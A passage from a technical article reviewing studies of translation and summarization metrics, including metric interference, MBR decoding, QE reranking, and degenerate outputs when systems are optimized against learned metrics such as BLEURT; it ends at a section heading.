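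A metric that uses these references can also rank systems in the wrong order. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compares GPT-3 with two systems trained on CNN/DailyMail's references: BRIO, a specialized summarizer, and T0, a general model that follows prompts. For 100 CNN articles from 2022, three readers per article chose the best and worst summary, with ties allowed. The three metrics in the table come from 500 older CNN articles that have references, and higher scores are better.

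| System | Readers' best choice | Readers' worst choice | ROUGE-L | QAEval (F1) | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 0.159 | 0.725 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 0.211 | 0.733 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 0.163 | 0.780 |

All three metrics rank GPT-3 last, although readers clearly preferred it. QuestEval, which uses no reference, ranks the systems in exactly the reverse of the readers' order. A reference-based and a reference-free metric can therefore agree and both be wrong, since both may reward the style of the same dataset. Goyal and colleagues point out that researchers chose the components of metrics like QuestEval by testing them on systems trained on these datasets.

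Learning a dataset's style seems to raise ROUGE by several points. T0 had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on the three datasets that were part of T0's training, and a slightly lower one on Newsroom, which was not. The metrics were computed on different articles from the ones the readers judged, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 7 ROUGE-L points in the opposite direction from the readers' preference. However, all three readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best for fewer than 30% of the articles they read.

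These results weaken the QuestEval case in particular. The summaries the greedy search found may be poor, but a low ROUGE-2 score on CNN/DailyMail is weak evidence of that, because summaries that readers prefer can also score low.

Some researchers now replace the highlights with summaries written by a language model, as in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025). These summaries are more coherent and cost little to produce. But they are pseudo-references, so scores against them may favor systems that write like that model.

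### What a reference adds

Poor references can still be informative. On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues found that the systems' relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with their ROUGE-L scores and 0.81 with their BLEURT scores. ROUGE-L underrated the language models relative to specialized summarizers, but a difference of more than 5 points between two language models usually matched the human ratings. On XSum, where most references were unfaithful, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness was −0.27. Reference-based metrics worked best for the qualities that the references had.

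The evidence for reference-based scores is more favorable in translation, where professionals write the references for the purpose. Lavie and colleagues report WMT25 results for 14 language pairs with references. The most accurate metrics at segment level were YiSi-1 (0.558), chrF (0.554) and BERTScore (0.553). YiSi-1 compares word vectors much as BERTScore does. All three metrics use the reference, and none learns from human ratings. The best entrant without a reference was GEMBA-v2, a prompted version of GPT-4.1 mini, which reached 0.533. The organizers were surprised that such simple metrics did so well. They suggest that the harder, longer source texts and the wider range of languages may be responsible, but they haven't established the cause.

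Three metrics had closely related versions with and without a reference, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Metric | System level, with reference | System level, without | Segment level, with reference | Segment level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 0.709 | 0.526 | 0.539 | 0.484 |

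The version with a reference was more accurate every time, but the reference may not be the only reason. COMET-22 and CometKiwi are built on different language models. The TASER submission also included scores from both versions for the two language pairs that had no references. The version designed to use a reference still did better on those pairs at segment level, by 0.528 to 0.493. References can't explain that 0.035 gap, so they may explain only part of the 0.050 gap in the table.

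The organizers also included a control metric that scores the candidate without using the source or a reference. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly above CometKiwi's 0.484. The control can't detect whether a fluent sentence is a translation of the source, so CometKiwi's accuracy on this test is little evidence that CometKiwi can. A fluent sentence that isn't a translation of the source is easier to detect with a reference, because the metric only has to compare two texts in the same language.

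The benefit depends on the quality of the reference. Lavie and colleagues compared two groups of language pairs. In the first group of five, human raters ranked the reference above every system, while in the second group of three, several systems did as well as the reference or better. For the five metrics based on matching words, characters or vectors, system-level accuracy was 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the second group. COMET-22, which also uses the source, lost only 0.04, and several reference-free language models gained up to 0.20. Part of that gain may be due to the languages, though, because the second group consists of translation into Russian, Chinese and German, which language models probably handle better than Icelandic or Estonian.

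Language models may since have caught up at segment level. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry for WMT's 2026 evaluation task that asks GPT-5.4 for a score without a reference or a list of errors. On WMT25's English-to-Chinese data, they compared it only with CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL, not with chrF or YiSi-1. Their paper also predates the official results, so it doesn't show whether such a judge now beats the simple reference-based metrics.

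### Translations that score well against any reference

A system can't directly maximize a reference-based metric when the reference is hidden, unless some text scores well against every reference. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation systems to maximize BLEURT and found such texts.

They first trained each system in the ordinary way, on source sentences and their human translations. They then continued with *minimum risk training*. For each training sentence, the system generates 12 candidates, the metric scores each one against the reference, and training shifts probability toward the candidates with better scores. In effect, it maximizes the expected score

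Σ P(*y* | *x*) × M(*y*, *r*), summed over the candidates *y*

For English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. The system had learned to translate many different sentences into the same text, which praises a hotel's location and staff twice and includes the non-word *hilfehilfsbereit*. It produced this exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differs by one capital letter for another 386. On a scale where a perfect translation scores about 1, BLEURT gave the text 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against the reference "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

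Yan and colleagues trace this partly to the data. The translation system's training set contains many hotel reviews, which makes such sentences easy for it to produce, and they suspect that BLEURT's own training data has a similar bias. The fault also depends on the language. When they trained on BLEURT for translation into English, the other metrics stayed stable or improved. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a different weakness. Training on it for German-to-English translation produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!"

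Lexical metrics are safer in this respect, because no text can share most of its words with every possible reference. Training on two metrics also helped. When Yan and colleagues combined BLEURT with BERTScore, the system again produced a different translation for almost every source. Combining BLEURT with COMET worked too, presumably because a text that scores too high on one neural metric doesn't necessarily do so on the other.

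This fault doesn't undermine BLEURT's scores for the translations that maximize Prism-src, because that search never used BLEURT and so wasn't steered toward its universal translations. But the fault does mean that hiding the reference isn't enough to protect a metric from optimization.

### Metric interference

Most optimization has less dramatic effects. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *metric interference*, in which developers evaluate a system with the metric they used to build it, or a related one. The interference is direct when developers use the metric to choose the final output, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when they use it in training, for example to select the training data.

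To test for direct interference, they had the translation model Tower-v2-7B generate 20 candidates for each source in WMT's 2023 test sets. They chose among these using MBR decoding with one of four utility metrics, and compared the results with greedy decoding. The table shows results for English to Chinese. The xCOMET and MetricX scores are from the versions that use references. Lower MetricX scores are better.

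| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Pombal and colleagues cite a conversion by which a COMET gain of that size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time, but they consider it too optimistic here. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX also improved, while BLEURT fell slightly. But in the other three translation directions (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), every neural metric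 improved whether the selection used COMET or BLEURT.

The averages don't show whether the selected translations are better but worded differently from the reference, or whether COMET overrates them. To distinguish between these explanations, Pombal and colleagues looked at individual segments and used a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the same model as a control. Its greedy translations are better than the small model's, and no metric was used to choose them. In that comparison, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. When COMET was used to select translations, the two metrics moved in the same direction for about 63% of segments, but for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

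Selecting with BLEURT had a similar but weaker effect on COMET. COMET's average fell slightly, but by less than the drop in chrF would normally imply. BLEURT and COMET have a correlation of 0.75 within a source, so COMET will often overrate the same candidates that BLEURT does.

Human ratings suggest that at least part of the shift is error in COMET. In WMT's 2024 English to Chinese data, Pombal and colleagues compared a Tower system that used MBR decoding with COMET to GPT-4, which did not. They measured each system's lead over four others in both COMET points and human scores. For the same lead in human scores, the Tower system had a larger lead in COMET points. The two systems are different models, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with chrF, but the results agree.

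A prompted or specially trained language-model judge has the same problem. For Chinese to English, selecting translations with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

Indirect interference usually did much less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They selected the pairs either at random or by taking those that scored highest on a reference-free metric. Filtering with CometKiwi improved scores on all nine evaluation metrics over random selection in every direction tested. For English to Chinese, chrF rose from 24.36 to 26.57 and COMET from 76.78 to 79.28. The metrics differed mainly in which filter came out best, and for this direction each metric used as a filter gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection.

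The one bad failure, however, was in English to German, where filtering with xCOMET lowered chrF from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46, although xCOMET's own score rose. The filter kept only the top 0.8% of the pool and seems to have picked poor training data.

### Correcting the score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST. It replaces a metric's score with the score one would expect from the other metrics. To correct COMET, for example, they proceed as follows:

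1. They take translations that no metric helped to choose, and score each one with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. They train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score of a segment from its other four scores.
3. They use the prediction in place of COMET when they evaluate systems that may have used it.

If COMET gives a selected translation 90, but ordinary translations with the same scores on four other metrics average 87 on COMET, the corrected score is about 87. This correction requires no human ratings, but if the other neural metrics are inflated too, it removes only part of the error.

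The test used WMT's 2024 competition, where a Tower system that used MBR decoding with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues used the same system-level measure as the WMT25 evaluation to assess how well each metric ordered pairs that included this system. The second column covers only the Tower system's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

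| Metric | All pairs with the Tower system | Pairs with strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET with MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all pairs, the correction made almost no difference (0.8277 before and 0.8278 after). It helped slightly against strong systems, but about 60% of that gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy was still only 0.27, up from 0.22. At segment level, accuracy against strong systems rose from 0.446 to 0.455.

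Other versions did better, with accuracy over all pairs reaching 0.866 when Pombal and colleagues predicted COMET from reference-based metrics only and trained on the output of all the other systems. With reference-free metrics only, accuracy stayed at 0.820. This is further evidence that references help, but 0.866 was the best result from 18 combinations tried on the same test data, so accuracy would probably be lower on new data.

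### Which comparisons are informative

A lexical metric is not necessarily the safest check on a system that optimizes a neural one, even though the two make different errors. In the WMT24 test, chrF was by far the least accurate metric, well behind the COMET score that the system had optimized. MBR decoding with COMET often picks wording that differs from the reference, which lowers chrF even when the translation is good. A 3.5-point fall in chrF therefore doesn't show that quality fell. A rise is more informative, because selection with a neural metric gives chrF no obvious unfair advantage. The improvement in both chrF and COMET after filtering with CometKiwi is good evidence that the filter helped.

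With a related neural metric, by contrast, a fall is more informative than a rise. If the translations were selected with COMET, a higher CometKiwi or xCOMET score is weak evidence of improvement, because these metrics share some of COMET's errors. A lower score would be a warning, since the shared errors should have raised it. BLEURT's slight fall for English to Chinese is a mild warning of this kind.

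By this standard, the evidence against maximizing Prism-src is fairly strong. BLEU and BLEURT compare texts in very different ways, neither was used in the search, and both scored the resulting translations well below those of the best systems. The evidence against maximizing QuestEval is weaker because it depends on a lexical metric and poor references.

QE reranking or MBR decoding with a neural metric typically raises scores on related metrics and lowers scores on lexical ones. Either change could be misleading, so people have to compare the selected translations with the ones the system would otherwise have produced.

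## What human raters say about translations picked by a metric

Human ratings of translations chosen by a neural metric began to appear in 2021. The early results were favorable for MBR decoding but unfavorable for QE reranking with COMET-QE, one of the methods in Deutsch and colleagues' search experiments.

### MBR decoding with BLEURT

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 random samples for each source from a translation model with 375 million parameters. For each of five utility metrics, they then used MBR decoding to choose one sample. Professional translators marked errors in the results under the MQM protocol, in which lower scores are better. The table shows the English-to-German scores. The first row is for a human translation other than the one used as the reference.

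| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Both BLEURT selections had significantly fewer errors than beam search, although their BLEU scores were 5 and 9 points lower. The human translation also had a lower BLEU score than beam search, despite having by far the fewest errors. Translations selected by the newer version of BLEURT had 98 major errors in word choice for the context, compared with 151 for beam search, and 7 major omissions, compared with 18. For German to English, the newer version lowered the error score from 0.35 to 0.27, but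 that difference wasn't significant.

The gain depended on having a good translation model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model of 93 million parameters, and this time translators rated the output from 0 to 6. MBR decoding with BLEURT raised the smaller model's BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered its human rating from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, it raised the human rating from 4.47 to 4.67. The smaller model's candidates were apparently too poor to serve as pseudo-references.

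### QE reranking with COMET-QE

The same study also used two versions of COMET-QE to select from the larger model's 1,000 samples. The translators rated these selections 4.05 and 3.44, both below the 4.47 for beam search. The first version's average score was 60.6 for its own selections, 36.0 for beam search, and 39.7 for the human translation.

Some of the selected translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues point out that random sampling produces some very bad candidates. MBR decoding penalizes candidates that differ from the rest, but QE reranking rejects a bad candidate only if the metric scores it poorly.

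*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reports a test closer to the one by Deutsch and colleagues. It used Facebook's 2019 English-to-German and English-to-Russian translation models, which had also supplied the candidates in their experiment, and two much smaller models, for English to German and English to French. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5.

| How the translation was chosen | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
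|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Weighted reference-free scores | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Weighted scores, then MBR with COMET | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Translations selected with COMET-QE alone had the lowest rating in every column, although the difference from beam search was tiny for the small German model. In a second evaluation, annotators marked individual errors in translations from the large models only. Selecting with COMET-QE raised major errors in German from 139 to 204 and critical errors in Russian from 49 to 80.

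Two reference-based metrics, COMET and BLEURT, rose in all four tests despite the decline. BLEU fell in all four, from 36.0 to 29.8 for the large German model. Its fall correctly indicated a problem with COMET-QE here, but its earlier fall under MBR decoding with BLEURT had been misleading.

These ratings supply much of the evidence missing from Deutsch and colleagues' experiment. They show that COMET-QE can choose worse translations from a strong system's candidates, and that the low BLEU scores weren't merely due to different wording. The two experiments aren't an exact match, because these candidates were sampled from a single model rather than produced by beam search with Facebook's full system.

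The method in the third row of the table is also reference-free. It uses a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's log-probability. References affect only the weights, which the researchers tuned to maximize the COMET score on separate validation data. This method matched or beat beam search in every case, and the improvement was significant for both small models. In the error-marking evaluation, it was also significantly better for Russian. Reranking without a reference can therefore help, and the poor results for COMET-QE alone come partly from relying on a single metric.

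### A test with Gemini

By 2024, language models were producing much more fluent translations than the systems in these studies. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested metric-based selection on translations from one such model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They also examined whether researchers could avoid inflated scores by evaluating translations with a different metric from the one that chose them.

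They sampled 128 candidates per source and selected among them with many reference-free and reference-based metrics. The table compares greedy decoding with two kinds of QE reranking, averaged over 14 language pairs. Lower scores are better for MetricX-QE and MetricX, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE | Chosen by CometKiwi23-XXL |
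|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | 1.16 | 0.349 | 0.940 |
| MetricX | 1.58 | 0.899 | 1.43 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 | 76.7 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

Reranking translations with MetricX-QE cut their MetricX-QE error score by 70%. Their xCOMET-XXL scores also improved, but their BLEURT scores got worse. This is the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues later studied. Here it occurs across families of metrics, since MetricX-QE and xCOMET-XXL come from different developers.

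For the human evaluation, Kovacs and colleagues used 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese to English. The same rater marked MQM errors in every system's translation of a segment, so differences in strictness between raters couldn't favor one system. But each segment had only one rater, which makes the scores noisier.

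None of the eight single metrics that they tested on human raters gave a general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the selected translations were significantly worse:

- MBR decoding with MetricX, for Chinese to English
- QE reranking with MetricX-QE, for English to Malayalam
- QE reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, a metric for African languages, for English to Swahili
- MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, a metric for Indian languages, for English to Malayalam

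Other neural metrics, including xCOMET-XXL, had scored these selections significantly higher than greedy decoding's output. Switching to a different evaluation metric therefore didn't solve the problem when that metric was also neural and gave high scores to similar translations.

### Better style, worse accuracy

The types of errors raters marked help explain why selection stopped working. For most language pairs, single-metric selection increased accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions. But it reduced errors in style, terminology and local conventions, and generally reduced fluency errors in languages with plenty of training data.

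Kovacs and colleagues break down the results by type of text for the German and Chinese pairs. The table compares greedy decoding with QE reranking by MetricX-QE, in average error points per segment. The last two columns combine fluency with all remaining categories.

| Text | Accuracy errors, greedy | Accuracy errors, MetricX-QE | Other errors, greedy | Other errors, MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
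| English to German: news | 0.65 | 2.14 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| English to German: user reviews | 2.32 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| English to German: Mastodon posts | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| English to German: speech | 1.77 | 1.66 | 1.82 | 0.95 |
| Chinese to English: news | 3.03 | 3.39 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Chinese to English: user reviews | 1.23 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Chinese to English: manuals | 1.38 | 2.46 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

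Accuracy got worse in five of the seven kinds of text, while the other errors decreased or barely changed in six. Each row covers only part of the 400 segments, so single rows are noisy. For MetricX-QE, no row showed a significant difference in total errors. CometKiwi23-XXL had a higher error total than greedy decoding in all seven rows, but the difference was significant only for Mastodon posts.

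In one example from the study, a customer calls a shop to ask whether an order has shipped. In the Chinese source, the seller said "not yet" and could ship it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon", in which the rater marked one minor fluency error. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET-XXL picked a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". This reads naturally, but the source doesn't mention stock, and the rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors.

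MBR decoding caused this mistake. With QE reranking, MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL each chose a translation in which the rater found no errors. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that utility metrics like MetricX are vulnerable because they compare a candidate only with the pseudo-references, without using the source. If many candidates contain the same fluent but invented detail, it will look correct. This can't explain all the accuracy errors, because MetricX-QE uses the source and still made accuracy worse in most kinds of text.

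### Combining metrics

Using several metrics together to choose a translation was the remedy that worked. Kovacs and colleagues ranked all 128 candidates on each metric, from 0 for the best to 127 for the worst, and picked the candidate with the lowest average rank. Using ranks avoids having to convert the metrics' different scores to a common scale.

The shop example shows how this can help. The table ranks three of its translations by the study's scores, with 0 as the best rank. CometKiwi23-XXL chose the third translation. Three of these metrics scored the translations against the human reference, but in actual decoding they would use pseudo-references.

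| Translation | MetricX | MetricX-QE | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank | Human error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not yet" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| "not ready yet" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both rank the wrong translation first, but the other three metrics rank it last, so the average favors the translation without errors. Averaging works here because the metrics err in different ways. If all five had overrated the stock translation, averaging would not have corrected the error.

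The most successful ensemble in the human evaluation combined nine general metrics licensed for commercial use with specialized ones for African and Indian languages. Across all six language pairs, raters found significantly fewer errors in its selections than in greedy output (p < 0.001). It had the best score in every pair except English to Hindi. By text type, it beat greedy decoding in five of seven cases but did slightly worse on news in both directions.

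This gives only limited support to reference-free selection, because only one of the nine general metrics, MetricX-QE, is reference-free. The others compare candidates with pseudo-references, and four of them are lexical metrics that favor wording shared by many candidates. The researchers also built ensembles from reference-free metrics alone, but didn't have people rate the translations those ensembles selected. The best human evidence for combining purely reference-free scores is still the older test with tuned weights.

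Ensembles also take more computation. Comparing each of 128 candidates with all 128 takes 16,384 calculations per metric, whereas QE reranking takes 128. To reduce this, Kovacs and colleagues also tried running MBR decoding on only the 32 candidates with the best reference-free scores, which needs 1,024 comparisons. In the shop example, using MetricX-QE for the first step and MetricX for the second selected a translation with a 5-point accuracy error. The two metrics are closely related, so the second step was unlikely to correct the first step's mistakes.

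*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct a single utility metric without adding others. MBR decoding produces a table of scores with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, and normally averages each row. Before averaging, the method uses singular value decomposition to split the table into a sum of simpler patterns ordered by strength. It keeps the strongest one to three and discards the rest, on the theory that real agreement among candidates is a strong pattern and the metric's quirks are mostly weak ones.

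For English to German with BLEURT as the utility metric, keeping only the strongest pattern lowered BLEURT from 61.1 to 60.1 and raised BLEU from 21.8 to 22.3. COMET rose by only 0.1. Keeping two or three patterns reduced the benefit, and the method didn't help when BLEU was the utility metric. These main results include no human ratings, so they show less overfitting to BLEURT but not that the translations are better. The method also can't be applied to QE reranking, because it needs a table of scores and QE reranking gives each candidate only one score.

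### Why the newer result is less favorable

Kovacs and colleagues were surprised that single metrics didn't help, since several earlier studies, including Freitag's, had found that people preferred MBR or QE output. Their main explanation is that translation models have improved. In the 2021 study, the human translation into German had far fewer errors than any machine output. With Gemini, raters gave greedy output better scores than the professional references in all six language pairs. The references may have been poor, though they still did better on user reviews and manuals.

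If greedy output is already fluent, selection can improve fluency only a little, and the loss of accuracy matters more. Earlier gains may have come largely from fluency and style. The researchers also checked whether selection failed because the metrics had been trained on few texts like Mastodon posts and speech transcripts, but the kind of text had no clear effect.

Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) provide some independent support in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*. They found a significant mismatch between the rankings of reference-free metrics and the final human judgments of quality. The metrics matched quality better for older neural translation systems than for general-purpose language models. An unchanged metric may therefore become less useful for selection as developers move to language models.

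Agreement with human ratings was also low in the Gemini study. The table gives segment-level correlations with the raters' MQM scores, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Metric | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Hindi | English to Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.130 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.264 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.140 |
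| xCOMET-XL, with pseudo-references | 0.336 | 0.134 | 0.093 | 0.168 |
| Average of three metrics, with pseudo-references | 0.348 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.184 |

A tau of 0.046 means that, ignoring ties, MetricX-QE ordered about 52% of English-to-German pairs correctly, hardly better than chance. The last row averages xCOMET-XXL, xCOMET-XL and COMET-22, and this average correlates with the human ratings only slightly better than xCOMET-XL does alone. Kovacs and colleagues concluded from these correlations that an untested metric was unlikely to have chosen much better translations.

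These agreement figures probably understate how well the metrics score ordinary candidates. Most of the rated translations had already been selected by some metric, so the obviously bad ones were gone and the remaining differences were hard to judge. But reranking involves choosing among high-scoring candidates, so low agreement on those candidates limits the gain from reranking.

Metrics did better in a smaller study of an easier task, choosing between two translations. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), annotators scored 200 pairs of English-to-Spanish translations without knowing which one automatic metrics had picked. They preferred the metrics' pick in 112 pairs and the rejected translation in 66, with 22 ties. The average scores were close, at 74.97 and 72.79. The pairs came from training data, and the comparison didn't include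 greedy output. A metric that often picks the better of two translations can still fail to find one better than greedy output among 128 candidates.

The Gemini results come from one translation model and one sampling method, and the study translated segment by segment. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) reports improvements from reranking whole documents with several reference-free metrics, but it measures them with BLEURT, whose scores had also risen when COMET-QE chose worse translations.

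### The effect of more candidates

In theory, more candidates help until the metric's errors begin to determine the choice. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest search with human ratings. The study used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Four bilingual annotators rated English to Japanese translations on ESA's 100-point scale, with 50 segments for each model size.

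| Model size | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Human ratings improved at every model size, and with the largest model the selected translations scored slightly above the human reference, at 73.5. Selection also let smaller models overtake larger ones. The best of 1,024 translations from the 14-billion-parameter model was about as good as a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model. BLEU and chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, did not reflect these gains. Their scores peaked at about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

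This study and the Gemini study used different baselines, which may help explain why their results seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues compared the winner with one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy output. A random sample can include unlikely words that greedy decoding would avoid, so some of the gain over random samples probably comes from removing bad ones. The gain was much smaller for the strongest models, which fits the idea that selection improves translations less when the model is better. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 segments per model size. The 7-billion-parameter model's random samples even scored below those of the 3-billion-parameter model.

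Later work on search size has relied on automatic metrics. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates per source and measured how quickly the selected translation's COMET-22 score improved. For one translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the others kept improving. Sentences gained more when the model was uncertain about its next token, but this uncertainty poorly predicted how many candidates a sentence needed. The study had no human ratings, and for MBR decoding it used COMET-22 both to choose the translations and to measure the gain.

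*Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for stopping the search early. The program generates eight candidates at a time and stops once the best score has changed very little over several rounds. The table shows results on WMT's 2024 test sets for QE reranking with CometKiwi, using the shortest stopping window in the main results. GEMBA scores come from a prompted language model, and scores closer to zero are better.

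| Translation model | CometKiwi, stopped early | CometKiwi, all 512 | chrF++, stopped early | chrF++, all 512 | GEMBA, stopped early | GEMBA, all 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.807 | 0.822 | 40.72 | 39.61 | −8.10 | −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma | 0.830 | 0.838 | 44.57 | 43.59 | −2.98 | −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 48.77 | 47.67 | −2.03 | −2.37 |

The full search raised CometKiwi's score for all three models. GEMBA's score also improved for Qwen3, the weakest translator of the three, but got worse for the two specialized translation models. MBR decoding with COMET-22 showed no comparable decline for those two. This pattern is consistent with overoptimization, and GEMBA works differently enough from CometKiwi to be a useful check. But the differences are small, and without human ratings it isn't certain that quality fell. Stopping early is attractive either way because it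 made QE reranking eight to nine times as fast.

For English to Icelandic, the failure of a large search is obvious without human ratings. Tan and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5 translated a passage about the oversight of jails. The single random sample was mostly nonsense in something resembling Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The highest-scoring of 256 candidates switched to Chinese partway through and scored 0.41. The highest-scoring of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80.

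The Chinese text conveys much of the source's meaning, which may be why it scored so highly on a metric built on a multilingual language model. Reference-based neural metrics didn't reveal the problem either, since their average scores for Icelandic kept rising as the number of candidates grew. chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, because Chinese characters can't match an Icelandic reference. In this case the drop in a lexical metric reflected a real error, which a developer could prevent by discarding candidates in the wrong language before scoring.

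## Training a model on a reference-free score

QE reranking selects among candidates from an unchanged translation model, so when the metric overrates a bad candidate, only that one translation is affected. Training on the metric's scores changes the model to produce more of whatever scored well, so a rare fault that the metric overrates can become more common.

In the earlier example, 1% of translations are defective and the metric scores them above all others. If the model samples eight candidates per source, the highest-scoring one is defective with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. If training made the model produce defective translations at that rate, 47% of the top-scoring candidates in the next round would be defective, and 99% in the round after that. Three rounds of picking from eight are equivalent to picking once from 8³ = 512. Real training moves only part of the way in each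 round, so the defect spreads more slowly. Improvements that raise the score spread in the same way, which is why developers train on metrics.

Training can also produce texts that reranking never would, because each round starts from a model that the previous rounds have already changed. This is how the systems Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT came to translate unrelated sentences as praise for a hotel.

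### A model that learned the wrong language

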